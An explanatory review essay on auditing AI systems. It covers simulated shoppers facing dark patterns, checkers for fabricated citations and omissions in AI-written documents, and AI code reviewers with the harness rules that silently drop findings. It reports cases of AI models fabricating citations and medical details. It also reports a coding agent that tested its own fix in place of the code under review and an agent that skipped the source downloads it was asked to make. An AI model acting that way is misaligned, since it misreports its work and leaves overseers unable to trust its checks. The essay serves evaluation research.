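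For an audit, the twins' reviews are more worrying than their choice of chair. Some people were frustrated that Rufus got their gender wrong and showed them the wrong clothes. The twins rarely reported frustration and mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and organised.

Simulators could be wrong about individuals and still rank two designs correctly. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested this with three versions of a system that summarises articles, two of which learned from the user's edits. When GPT-4o played the user, both learning versions did better than the third after a single round. With 30 people, one learning version showed no significant improvement over ten rounds. The other improved, but perhaps only because tired participants had started just deleting sentences. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children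 were also longer than people's, at 157 tokens (words or parts of words) against 88.

This is weak evidence about any particular design, because the human groups had 8 to 13 members and Gröner and Chiou excluded more than half of the people who finished. Still, a team that had relied on the simulation would have expected a clear benefit from both learning versions.

### Does the same trick fool both?

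To find dark patterns, a simulated user has to fall for the same designs that people do. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with code that inserts dark patterns into 55 live websites as the pages load, and 313 tasks in which users encounter them. Twenty-nine people each did 10 to 20 of the tasks, believing they were in a study of online shopping. Afterwards, 25 of them thought the inserted patterns came from the sites.

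Five agents attempted the same tasks. The table shows how often people avoided each pattern, and the lowest and highest avoidance rates among the agents.

| Dark pattern | People (%) | Lowest agent (%) | Highest agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More prominent button for the site's choice | 100.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| Apparently forced action, such as an app download | 91.7 | 82.9 | 91.7 |
| Fake social proof | 90.9 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
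| Pop-up ad | 86.2 | 65.5 | 100.0 |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85.3 | 82.9 | 97.1 |
| Disguised ad | 60.0 | 45.2 | 83.9 |
| Trick wording | 46.7 | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| Preselected option | 44.1 | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Hidden information | 17.6 | 8.3 | 14.7 |
| All patterns | 67.5 | 62.4 | 68.3 |

The overall rates for people and agents are very close, and the same three patterns were hardest for both. Guo and colleagues conclude that agents can usefully stand in for people like their participants, who were young, well educated and frequent online shoppers. They found no statistically significant difference between people and agents on any single pattern, but each figure comes from only a few dozen trials, so the study could have missed fairly large differences.

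Such differences would matter in an audit. If 1,000 customers who don't want the newsletter reached the retailer's checkout, 559 would end up on the mailing list at the human rate for preselected options, compared with between 633 and 867 at the agents' rates. An audit using any of the five agents would reveal the problem with the ticked box but overestimate the harm.

An audit's conclusion about pop-up ads could depend on which agent the auditor uses. Humans clicked the ads at a rate of 138 in 1,000. The Browser Use software running GPT-5 avoided every pop-up, so an auditor who relied on it would miss the harm. OpenAI's agent clicked at a rate of 345 in 1,000, so an auditor who used it might rush to fix a fairly minor problem.

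Guo and colleagues traced some of these differences to the agents' inputs. Browser Use gives its model the page's elements and a screenshot with boxes drawn around them, so even a close button that people could hardly see was marked. With disguised ads, the box sometimes enclosed the fake button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. The two agents that received only plain screenshots did better on disguised ads and worse on pop-ups.

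People and agents may fail for different reasons even when they fail equally often. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 dark patterns, each on its own purpose-built site. Both groups had trouble with preselected options, trick questions, hidden information and forced disclosure of data. People skimmed the page or did what they usually do on such sites, while the agents concentrated on completing the task. Two agents mentioned a preselected box for sharing data in their reasoning but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task.

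This could mislead an auditor who tests a repair. If the retailer puts a bold notice beside the newsletter box, customers who used to skim past the box may now untick it. An agent that already noticed the box and left it ticked will probably do so again, so the test will show no benefit even if the repair helps real customers.

In Tang and colleagues' results, agents sometimes overstate a design's harm to people and sometimes understate it. One site slipped an extra item into the basket. Seven in ten people removed it, but four of the six agents did not, so a test with those four would overstate the harm. Another site made an optional registration look compulsory. Only 40% of people avoided registering, but at least three agents did, so a test with those three would find no harm. Because the study used only one site per pattern, these results can't establish how often agents or people respond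 this way to each pattern in general.

The two commercial agents in the study, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, often stopped to ask the user before accepting terms or sharing data. This is sensible for an assistant, but it makes the agent a less realistic simulated customer, because a real customer has nobody to ask. An auditor who counts each pause as a trap avoided will make the shop look safer than it is.

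*What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real and simulated clicks and found that when a label clearly matches the task, the model predicts the designer's intention better than it predicts what users do. The paper warns that this can give design teams false confidence, and that they may also spend effort on problems the model has made up. In tests of privacy choices, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that simulated users were often too cautious. Real people disclosed more when they had explicit control over their data, but some simulated users disclosed less. A shop testing a reassuring privacy panel on such simulated users could therefore wrongly conclude that it makes customers disclose less.

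### Harm that arrives months later

A simulated session usually ends when the shopper completes the task, so it can miss the cost of an unwanted subscription. If the retailer offers a free month of membership that renews at $8, a simulated customer may be satisfied at checkout because the first payment comes after the session ends.

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, but people usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out. This can reward advice that sounds good but doesn't work well. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this problem with hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator rates an answer after seeing a simulation of what happens later. Across three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this method produced significantly more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

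Those experiments were about AI advisers, but an auditor could apply the idea to shops. She could set the clock in a test copy of the shop three months ahead, let the membership renew, show the simulated customer the resulting bank statement, and check whether the customer expected the charges. This is easier in one respect than simulating the results of advice, because the shop's own code determines the payments, so no model has to predict them.

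It is harder to predict when a customer will notice. *UXAgent*'s simulated users store what they observe in a memory, so one that has read the renewal terms may still have them on record months later. People forget, and many don't read their statements. If a customer has probability q of noticing each payment and cancels as soon as she does, then

average number of payments = 1 ÷ q

If the customer has a one in four chance, q, of checking each statement, she makes four $8 payments on average, or $32. A simulated customer that checks every statement makes only one, so the audit understates the loss by three quarters. The auditor could clear the simulated customer's memory of the checkout before showing it the statement, but can learn q only from real refund requests and cancellations. *RLHS* cautions that a simple query may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

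### When to rely on simulators

Despite these problems, simulators have advantages. Lu and colleagues interviewed six practitioners, who said it takes three months to over a year to get from an idea to the end of an A/B test. Their teams compete for visitors and often get only one attempt at a design. A team can run simulated users on its own schedule and test every new version with the same personas. Guo and colleagues add that some dark patterns exploit people's emotional weaknesses, so it may be unethical to test them on people before trying them on agents.

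The evidence on comparing designs is less favourable. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) cites a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulator with both rates would report a difference between two checkout pages about equally often whether or not there was one.

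More detailed personas don't reliably help. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang et al., 2026) reran 12 published experiments with ten models. The best combination of model and persona scored 0.59 out of 1 on the paper's measure of how likely simulated participants are to support the same conclusions as people. Adding a backstory raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.50 to 0.67 on experiments about individual judgement, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games.

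Hullman and colleagues separate two uses of simulation. In exploratory work, researchers simulate many designs to decide which to test on people, and a wrong answer mostly costs them time. To estimate how people will behave, they need human data to correct the simulator. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected rate = rate in the large simulation + (human rate − simulated rate in a shared sample)

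Suppose 70% of 1,000 simulated customers leave the newsletter box ticked. The auditor also tests 100 real customers and a simulated twin of each, and 56 of the people and 66 of the twins leave it ticked. The twins' rate is 10 percentage points too high, so the auditor corrects the 70% to 60%. This removes the simulator's average bias if the 100 people are a fair sample of the shop's customers.

The auditor could also just use the 56% from her 100 people. The corrected figure is more precise only if each twin predicts its own person's choices fairly well. When people's and twins' choices vary equally, the correlation between them must be above 0.5 for this simple correction to improve precision. (More refined versions give the simulation less weight when it tracks people poorly.) Sun and colleagues' twins took such different routes from their originals that an auditor shouldn't assume a correlation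 that high.

Other proposed conditions are easier to meet. Zhou and colleagues recommend running all the tasks with simulators, then repeating a smaller set with people to see whether the conclusions hold. The smaller set should include easy and hard tasks from each domain. Seshadri and colleagues want results from several simulators, since changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. For teams at an early stage, *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) proposes first comparing the simulator's output with public data and reporting how closely the two match.

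An audit needs few human testers if the trap catches many people. If a preselected option catches 56% of customers, as in SusBench, a test with five customers has a 98% chance of catching at least one. A pop-up that catches 14% needs about 20 people for a 95% chance. The retailer could test her checkout on a handful of customers and use simulated ones to search the rest of the site for pages that should also be tested on real people. If a simulated customer falls into a trap, she can replay the session and judge the page herself, but if none does, she has learned little about how her real customers will fare.

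## Checking generated documents

The retailer's refund policy unlawfully declares all sales final. Simulated shoppers may never expose the fault, because a shopper who reads the policy concludes that she can't return her mug. A false sentence causes harm only when a reader relies on it, and the person harmed may never have seen the document.

### Readers who relied on the text

*Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a decision of the Court of Appeals of Georgia, shows that invented cases can end up in a court order. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before it went through. The judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had cited both earlier and appears to have drafted the order. The appeals court threw the order out, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500. It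 suspected that generative AI was involved but made no finding on how the cases got into the order. Of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief, seven were to invented cases and four were to real but irrelevant ones.

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), examined how the province had approved 20 suppliers. Each scribe took notes on two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 fabricated information and suggested steps that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. The province's evaluators approved most of the systems despite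 noticing inaccuracies in their notes. In a real patient's record, a wrong drug can go uncorrected until another doctor prescribes from it.

Consultancies have had the same trouble. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a health-care report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under real researchers' names. In 2026, KPMG withdrew a report that appeared to contain many AI fabrications (The Irish Times, *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*, 2026).

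### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Suppose the retailer's assistant also writes a product page for a new mug:

> The blue mug with the gold rim keeps tea hot for 40 minutes, twice as long as the 25 minutes of an ordinary mug (Harlow and Reyes, 2023). It is dishwasher-safe, according to the maker's care sheet. If the rim fades within a year, we will refund the full price.

Harlow and Reyes never wrote such a study. The care sheet is real and reads: "The glaze is dishwasher-safe. Wash gold-rimmed mugs by hand. Never put them in a microwave."

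The checker first splits the paragraph into claims small enough to be simply true or false:

1. The blue mug with the gold rim keeps tea hot for 40 minutes (Harlow and Reyes).
2. An ordinary mug keeps tea hot for 25 minutes (Harlow and Reyes).
3. Forty minutes is twice as long as 25.
4. The blue mug with the gold rim is dishwasher-safe (care sheet).
5. The shop refunds the full price if the rim fades within a year.

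Each claim must make sense on its own, so "it" in the second sentence becomes "the blue mug with the gold rim". A careless splitter might write only "the mug is dishwasher-safe". That seems to match the care sheet's first sentence, so the error would be hidden before anyone checked a source.

Checking every claim in a long document takes a lot of work, so some systems check only a selection. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, an AI reviewer of scientific papers. Its citation module picks one important statement for every ten thousand characters, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious. In a paper with 60 cited claims, it would check at most 13, or 22%. These are meant to be the most important claims, but the module would not check the other 47 against their sources, even if they contained errors.

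### Does the source exist?

For each cited source, a program searches scholarly databases and compares the title, authors and year with what it finds. It has to compare all three because invented references can contain real details. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) lists the forms that invented references took in papers accepted at a major AI conference. Some had real identifiers that led to unrelated papers, and others were "Frankenstein" references assembled from parts of several real ones. A check that only follows the link would miss the first kind.

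In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Thirty-three of the references were bad because the source could not be found or details such as the title or authors were wrong. The recall and precision in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
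|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97 | 47 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94 | 48 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88 | 51 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73 | 31 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55 | 47 |

HalRef flagged 74% of all references and 73% of the bad ones, so it did no better than flagging references at random. This may be because it is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences.

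RefChecker missed only one bad reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. That is tolerable when a third of the references are bad, but in ordinary papers far fewer are. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that 0.39% of references in 2025 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, were invented. At RefChecker's error rates, checking 1,000 references from those papers would produce about four correct warnings and 505 false ones, more than most people would read through.

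Checking can be much more accurate if the references are easy to read. *GhostCite* (2026) collected 331,809 citations that language models had written in a fixed, machine-readable format, and judged half of them invalid. A hand check of 400 citations from each group confirmed all of the valid judgments and 392 of the invalid ones. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 2%, or 20 false warnings in the same 1,000 references. Badalova and Mayr's tools often had to extract references from PDF files, and extraction errors were one of their main problems. An auditor who controls the generator can avoid these errors by having it output references as structured data.

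For the mug page, the search finds the care sheet but not Harlow and Reyes, so claims 1 and 2 have no support. They might still be true, and the retailer could test them with a thermometer.

### Does the source support the claim?

Checking that each cited case exists would have caught seven of the 11 bad citations in the Georgia brief. The other four cases are real, and somebody had to read them to see that they were irrelevant. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that it is difficult to check whether a case supports the claim it is cited for, even when the checker knows which case the writer meant.

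The usual method is to give a language model the claim and the source, or a passage from it, and ask for a verdict. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives its rules for checking claims based on clinical guidelines. The model must judge each claim using only the quoted passage, not background knowledge, because otherwise a true claim could pass with a source that doesn't support it. The possible verdicts are full support, partial support, no support and contradiction. A claim counts as contradicted if the passage contradicts any point in it. If the model can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the less favourable one. It must also distinguish claims that overstate a point in the source from claims that add a new one, because the first kind needs softer wording and the second needs another source or deletion.

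Under these rules the care sheet contradicts claim 4, because it tells owners to wash gold-rimmed mugs by hand. A model could easily get this wrong, since the sheet is about the right product and contains the words "dishwasher-safe". *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had six models label claims paired with their sources. The models disagreed most about whether a source was relevant, typically when it was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. In one example, the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a real calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum.

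The same paper then scored eight models on 624 pairs and found no statistically distinguishable difference in how well they judged factual support, so a cheap model may do as well as an expensive one. But the council of six models supplied the reference answers, so the scores measure agreement with other models, and an error that most of the council made would count as correct.

### Figures and contradictions

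Claim 3 can be checked with simple arithmetic. Since 40 ÷ 25 = 1.6, the mug keeps tea hot 60% longer than an ordinary one, not twice as long. In a long document, the hard part is extracting the right numbers. In Skepthical, two models from different companies each list the paper's numerical statements, with a quotation for each, and the program keeps only statements on which both lists agree. A third model then extracts the number from the quoted passage without seeing the earlier result. If the numbers match, ordinary code does the calculation. These steps prevent false alarms from misread numbers, but they reduce recall because a statement that only one model listed is never checked.

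A checker has to compare passages with each other to find contradictions. A document with 200 claims has 19,900 possible pairs, so systems generally have a model read the whole text and look for conflicts. Skepthical's instructions include checking quantities that recur in different sections and confirming that every figure or table the text mentions is there. A checker that receives one page at a time will miss that Claim 5 contradicts the refund policy, which is on another page of the shop.

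### Errors planted in real papers

Zubeldia and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers find errors in scientific papers. They took 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all published after the models' training data ended, and made three faulty copies of each. Each copy had up to four planted errors: a misreported citation, an inconsistent number, a mathematical mistake and a general fault, such as an abstract that contradicts the body. The errors ranged from subtle (a quoted value slightly off) to blatant (a cited conclusion reversed). Twelve reviewers looked for the 357 errors. The researchers then used three models to judge whether each review had identified each error.

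The table gives the percentage of errors that six of the reviewers each detected, with astrophysics first and machine learning second. The long prompt contains Skepthical's full instructions, while the short one is a single sentence asking for a referee report. Claude Code is a coding agent that can run programs and download papers, and here it used Claude Opus 4.7.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
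|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7 / 60.0 | 91.1 / 86.7 | 71.4 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 75.6 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
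| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 4.4 | 2.4 / 11.1 | 26.7 / 28.9 | 11.9 / 11.1 |

Each figure for a single error type is based on about 45 errors, so differences of ten points often mean little. The tools clearly do worst on citations, though. Even Skepthical, which always downloads the cited papers, missed more than half of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but according to its logs it never did. An auditor who wants sources checked should make the download a fixed step in the program, or at least check the log for it.

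On the machine learning papers, three reviewers with the long prompt did about as well on citations as Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models' knowledge of that literature is good enough to recognise many errors from memory. By their count, general knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. A mug maker's care sheet is more like the astrophysics papers, or even harder to check from memory, because no model is likely to have memorised it.

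They also ran the reviewers on clean copies to measure false alarms. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, and 2.8% of them were clearly false. It raised 99 on the clean machine-learning papers, and 4.0% of those were clearly false. For single models with the long prompt, the share of clearly false flags ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

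These rates leave out ambiguous flags, so the share of flags worth acting on may be lower. Zubeldia and colleagues also built Skepthical, and they used its mathematics module to decide which mathematical flags were false, which probably favours Skepthical. Its lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics shrinks from 9.3 points to 1.7 when GPT-5.5 gets a more concise version of the long prompt. The detection figures are more reliable because the planted errors are known, although a person checked the judges' decisions for only one paper.

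### What isn't on the page

After the retailer corrects all five claims, every sentence on the mug page is true. But the page still omits the care sheet's warning not to microwave the mug, whose metal rim may spark. No step of the pipeline could have caught this omission, because each step starts from a claim on the page.

Litvak (2026) found the same limit in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. His first set was too easy for the models, so he had to make the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. On the final set, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged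 its absence.

Combining reviewers helps, but it produces a lot to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. He didn't measure how many were wrong.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLM judges detect omissions and other errors in clinical notes. They took consultation transcripts with notes they had checked for completeness, then removed one fact, such as an allergy, from some notes and added or altered one in others. A model judged each note against its transcript, and they tried eight versions of this judge with different instructions, answer formats and numbers of attempts. The judge rated the faulty version of a note lower than the clean one in 79% to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been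 removed, where guessing would give 50%.

In practice an auditor has only one version of the note. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, which is no better than chance. Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and having software optimise the prompt didn't produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues attribute this to an omission leaving the model nothing to point to, an explanation that also fits the trouble dark-pattern detectors have with missing elements.

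### Making the list first

As with interfaces, the remedy is a checklist, which replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a specific question about each fact. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest by severity. A model then checks whether the note contains each remaining fact. This procedure detected 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Giving a model the same steps in a single prompt, with enough room to reason, detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. That is a large improvement, but the single prompt still misses almost two thirds of the faulty notes. Both methods fail when a fact is missing from the section where it belongs but mentioned elsewhere in the note, for instance when the examination section omits a finding that the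 diagnosis refers to.

The list must also be short, because a good note leaves out much of what the doctor and patient said. A cruder version that listed about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the complete notes.

For the mug page, the list comes from the care sheet, which says that the glaze is dishwasher-safe but that gold-rimmed mugs must be washed by hand and must not go in a microwave. The page leaves out the microwave warning, so the checker reports it. The refund policy needs a list of what the law requires it to tell customers, and the retailer has to get that from a lawyer or an official guide. If she asks the assistant that wrote the policy, it may leave out the same points again. The independent list serves the same purpose as the team's rule about permission checks did for the shop's code.

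Human review is less reliable than it sounds. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so they at least didn't share the models' particular weakness there.

### How many notes are faulty

The same group counted errors in real products in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. One model proposed possible errors, two models from different companies tried to refute each one, and a third broke ties. By this standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one error. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where none could have taken place.

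Omissions turned up in 15.4% of the notes, or 154 in every 1,000. At the benchmark rates, the better of the two list-based methods would flag 57 of those 154, miss 97 and raise 52 false alarms. The real totals would differ, because the cut-offs that worked on the benchmark didn't carry over to the commercial scribes' notes.

The 15.4% is also probably too low. The refuting models upheld 32.2% of the proposed wrong doses but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. Some of that gap must come from weak proposals, and some may come from the models' difficulty with missing facts. A doctor on the team reviewed a sample without knowing the verdicts and judged 20 of the 21 upheld errors and all nine of the rejected ones to be genuine, though those nine came from the rejected errors that the models had rated most important.

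The definition of an error matters even more. For a fifth of the notes, Fox and colleagues replaced the instruction to refute a proposed error wherever defensible with a lenient one. The share of proposed errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had an error. A clinic comparing two suppliers' published error rates therefore needs to know what instructions the reviewers followed. If the instructions differ, the clinic should have the same reviewers check both products.

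## AI reviewers of code and what they miss

An AI reviewer is a language model that an auditor asks to find faults in a program. Unlike CodeQL, it doesn't need a query for each type of weakness, so it can in principle detect that the shop's order page never checks whose order it displays. The model runs inside a larger program, the harness, which selects the code the model reads and processes its answers, so either one can cause a fault to be missed.

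### From repository to report

Harnesses differ, but most go through some version of these steps:

1. **Selection.** The harness lists the project's files and leaves out those it takes to be irrelevant, such as images and tests. For a pull request, it may look only at the files that changed.
2. **Cutting.** A large project doesn't fit into the text a model can read at once, so the harness splits it up. Many harnesses map which functions call which, and keep only code that outsiders' data seems able to reach.
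3. **Finding.** The model reads each piece and proposes possible faults. Some harnesses start from the alarms of a scanner such as Semgrep.
4. **Confirmation.** A second pass tries to reproduce or refute each proposal.
5. **Filtering.** The harness removes duplicates and findings that match its exclusion rules, compares the rest with earlier results, and writes the report.

SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026) describes a company that scanned whole repositories and then ran narrower passes based on the patterns it found. The model had raised so many possible issues that the company redesigned its review process instead of adding human reviewers. Filters exist for this reason, but a real fault has to survive all of them:

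overall recall = share of faults in code the model reads × share of those it reports × share of those that survive the later steps

If the three shares are 90%, 80% and 85%, overall recall is their product, 61%. A perfect model would raise the second share to 100% but overall recall only to 77%, because the other losses happen outside the model.

### Losses that leave no trace

A report with no findings can mean that the code is clean, that the model misjudged a flaw, or that the flaw never reached the model or the report. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, studied the last case, which he calls a structural false negative. He examined 12 open-source harnesses, including two he helps maintain, and found 13 kinds of place where a fixed rule can drop a real vulnerability. He counted a loss as silent only if neither the report nor any other documented output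 recorded it.

Many misses happen before the model runs, while the harness is selecting code for it to review. The harness may fail to identify a file as code, fail to parse part of it, or skip it because of a keyword. It can confuse two functions, or match calls to functions incorrectly, and so treat code as unused. It can also stop when it reaches a limit on the number of files. In a pull request, it may leave out unchanged code that the change has made unsafe.

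Suppose the shop renews memberships in a nightly background task. No web page calls this task, so a harness that starts from the pages and follows their calls may treat it as dead code. A flaw in how the task handles customers' payment details would then never reach the model. OpenAnt, one of Evron's own harnesses, removes 96.4% of functions before any model runs, so a small error in its selection rules can have a large effect.

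A harness can also lose a flaw after the model has found it. Some harnesses treat a cut-off or badly formatted answer as "no vulnerability", and some downgrade a finding unless a second tool agrees. A new finding can be merged into an old record marked "fixed", and a stored verdict of "clean" can stay in use after the harness that produced it has changed. Harnesses also apply markers that suppress warnings, and some include security rules that no scan runs.

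In one of Evron's tests, six harnesses excluded the same vulnerable file before their models received its code, and five of them didn't report the exclusion. Running several harnesses therefore helps less if they share rules for excluding files. Evron didn't measure how often such losses occur in real projects, so nobody knows how much they lower recall. His evidence for six of the 13 kinds of loss comes from a single harness, and maintainers fixed many of the problems before he published.

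He mainly recommends that a harness list everything it skipped, record errors as "not analysed", and keep doubtful code in scope at a lower priority. Developers can also test a harness by changing a vulnerable program in ways that don't affect its behaviour and checking that the harness still reports the vulnerability. This test doesn't require a list of all the program's faults.

### What frontier models find

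The best models find many serious flaws when they are given the code. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models to search important software for vulnerabilities. According to SC Media, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by August. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

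In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), the open-source maintainer pancake recounts that he had used static analysis and fuzzing for years on radare2, a program of over a million lines, and had fixed all the bugs from an earlier OpenAI scan. He then received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, with steps to reproduce the flaws, and found no false alarms among them.

The reports alone don't establish that the scanner misses very little. The maintainer would have received the same 372 reports whether radare2 had 392 flaws, of which the scanner found 95%, or 3,720, of which it found 10%. Unless most of the 372 flaws were in newer code, the earlier scan had missed hundreds of them, and its results contained no sign of this.

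VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with a claimed true-positive rate of 94.2%. Neither figure measures how many flaws were missed, since the rate is precision, the share of reported findings that are real. VulnCheck questions the rate, partly because it is unclear how Anthropic treats duplicates and withdrawn findings, and notes that the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

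The record marks only 217 findings as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record covers only the open-source findings Anthropic reports itself, so it omits flaws that partners fixed in their own products. Still, an unfixed flaw can hurt users even if a reviewer has found it.

### Correct code that reviewers reject

To measure misses, several studies give reviewers a mix of correct and faulty programs, which also shows how often they reject correct code.

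Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the fullest asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. With the fullest prompt, the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected on one benchmark rose from 26.2% to 73.2%. (The paper calls such a rejection a "false negative", which is the opposite of a miss as defined here.) Across all the models, nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had made up.

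Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked the labels. One benchmark's original verification code defined its tests but never ran them. Farrag ran stronger tests and set aside programs with doubtful labels. He then compared disputed programs with their written requirements and found that 79 supposedly correct programs that had passed his first audit failed on valid inputs.

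The table shows the share of "correct" programs that the models rejected. The last two rows also include Java programs, and Farrag averaged their results slightly differently.

| Models and labels | Verdict only (%) | Explanation and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Newer models, audited labels | 10.6 | 16.0 |
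| Newer models, labels checked against requirements | 3.7 | 5.9 |

Fuller prompts make models reject more correct code, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared, because many of the rejected programs were faulty and had been mislabelled as correct. The last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

The newer models accepted only about 1% of faulty programs with either prompt, so in 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, they would catch 9.9 on average. With the fuller prompt, they would reject about two more correct programs but also supply nine fixes that pass the tests. That seems worthwhile if a person checks the fixes. An automatic system shouldn't apply them, because 29% of the fixes to programs that were already correct broke them or failed to run.

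Farrag also tried a coding agent that used GPT-6.2 Astra and could execute code. It caught all 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran commands, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Running the fix doesn't show whether the original was wrong, so an auditor should check the log to see which version the agent tested.

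### Twelve reviewers and 114 circuits

The same pattern appears in hardware. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review small modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of the 114 designs had a specification, a correct module and a faulty one, and simulations confirmed which was which. The reviewer saw one module at a time.

The 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and 11 of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the precision each would have if only one module in ten were faulty, calculated from its two error rates.

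| Model | Faulty modules missed (%) | Correct modules rejected (%) | Precision if 10% are faulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 17 |

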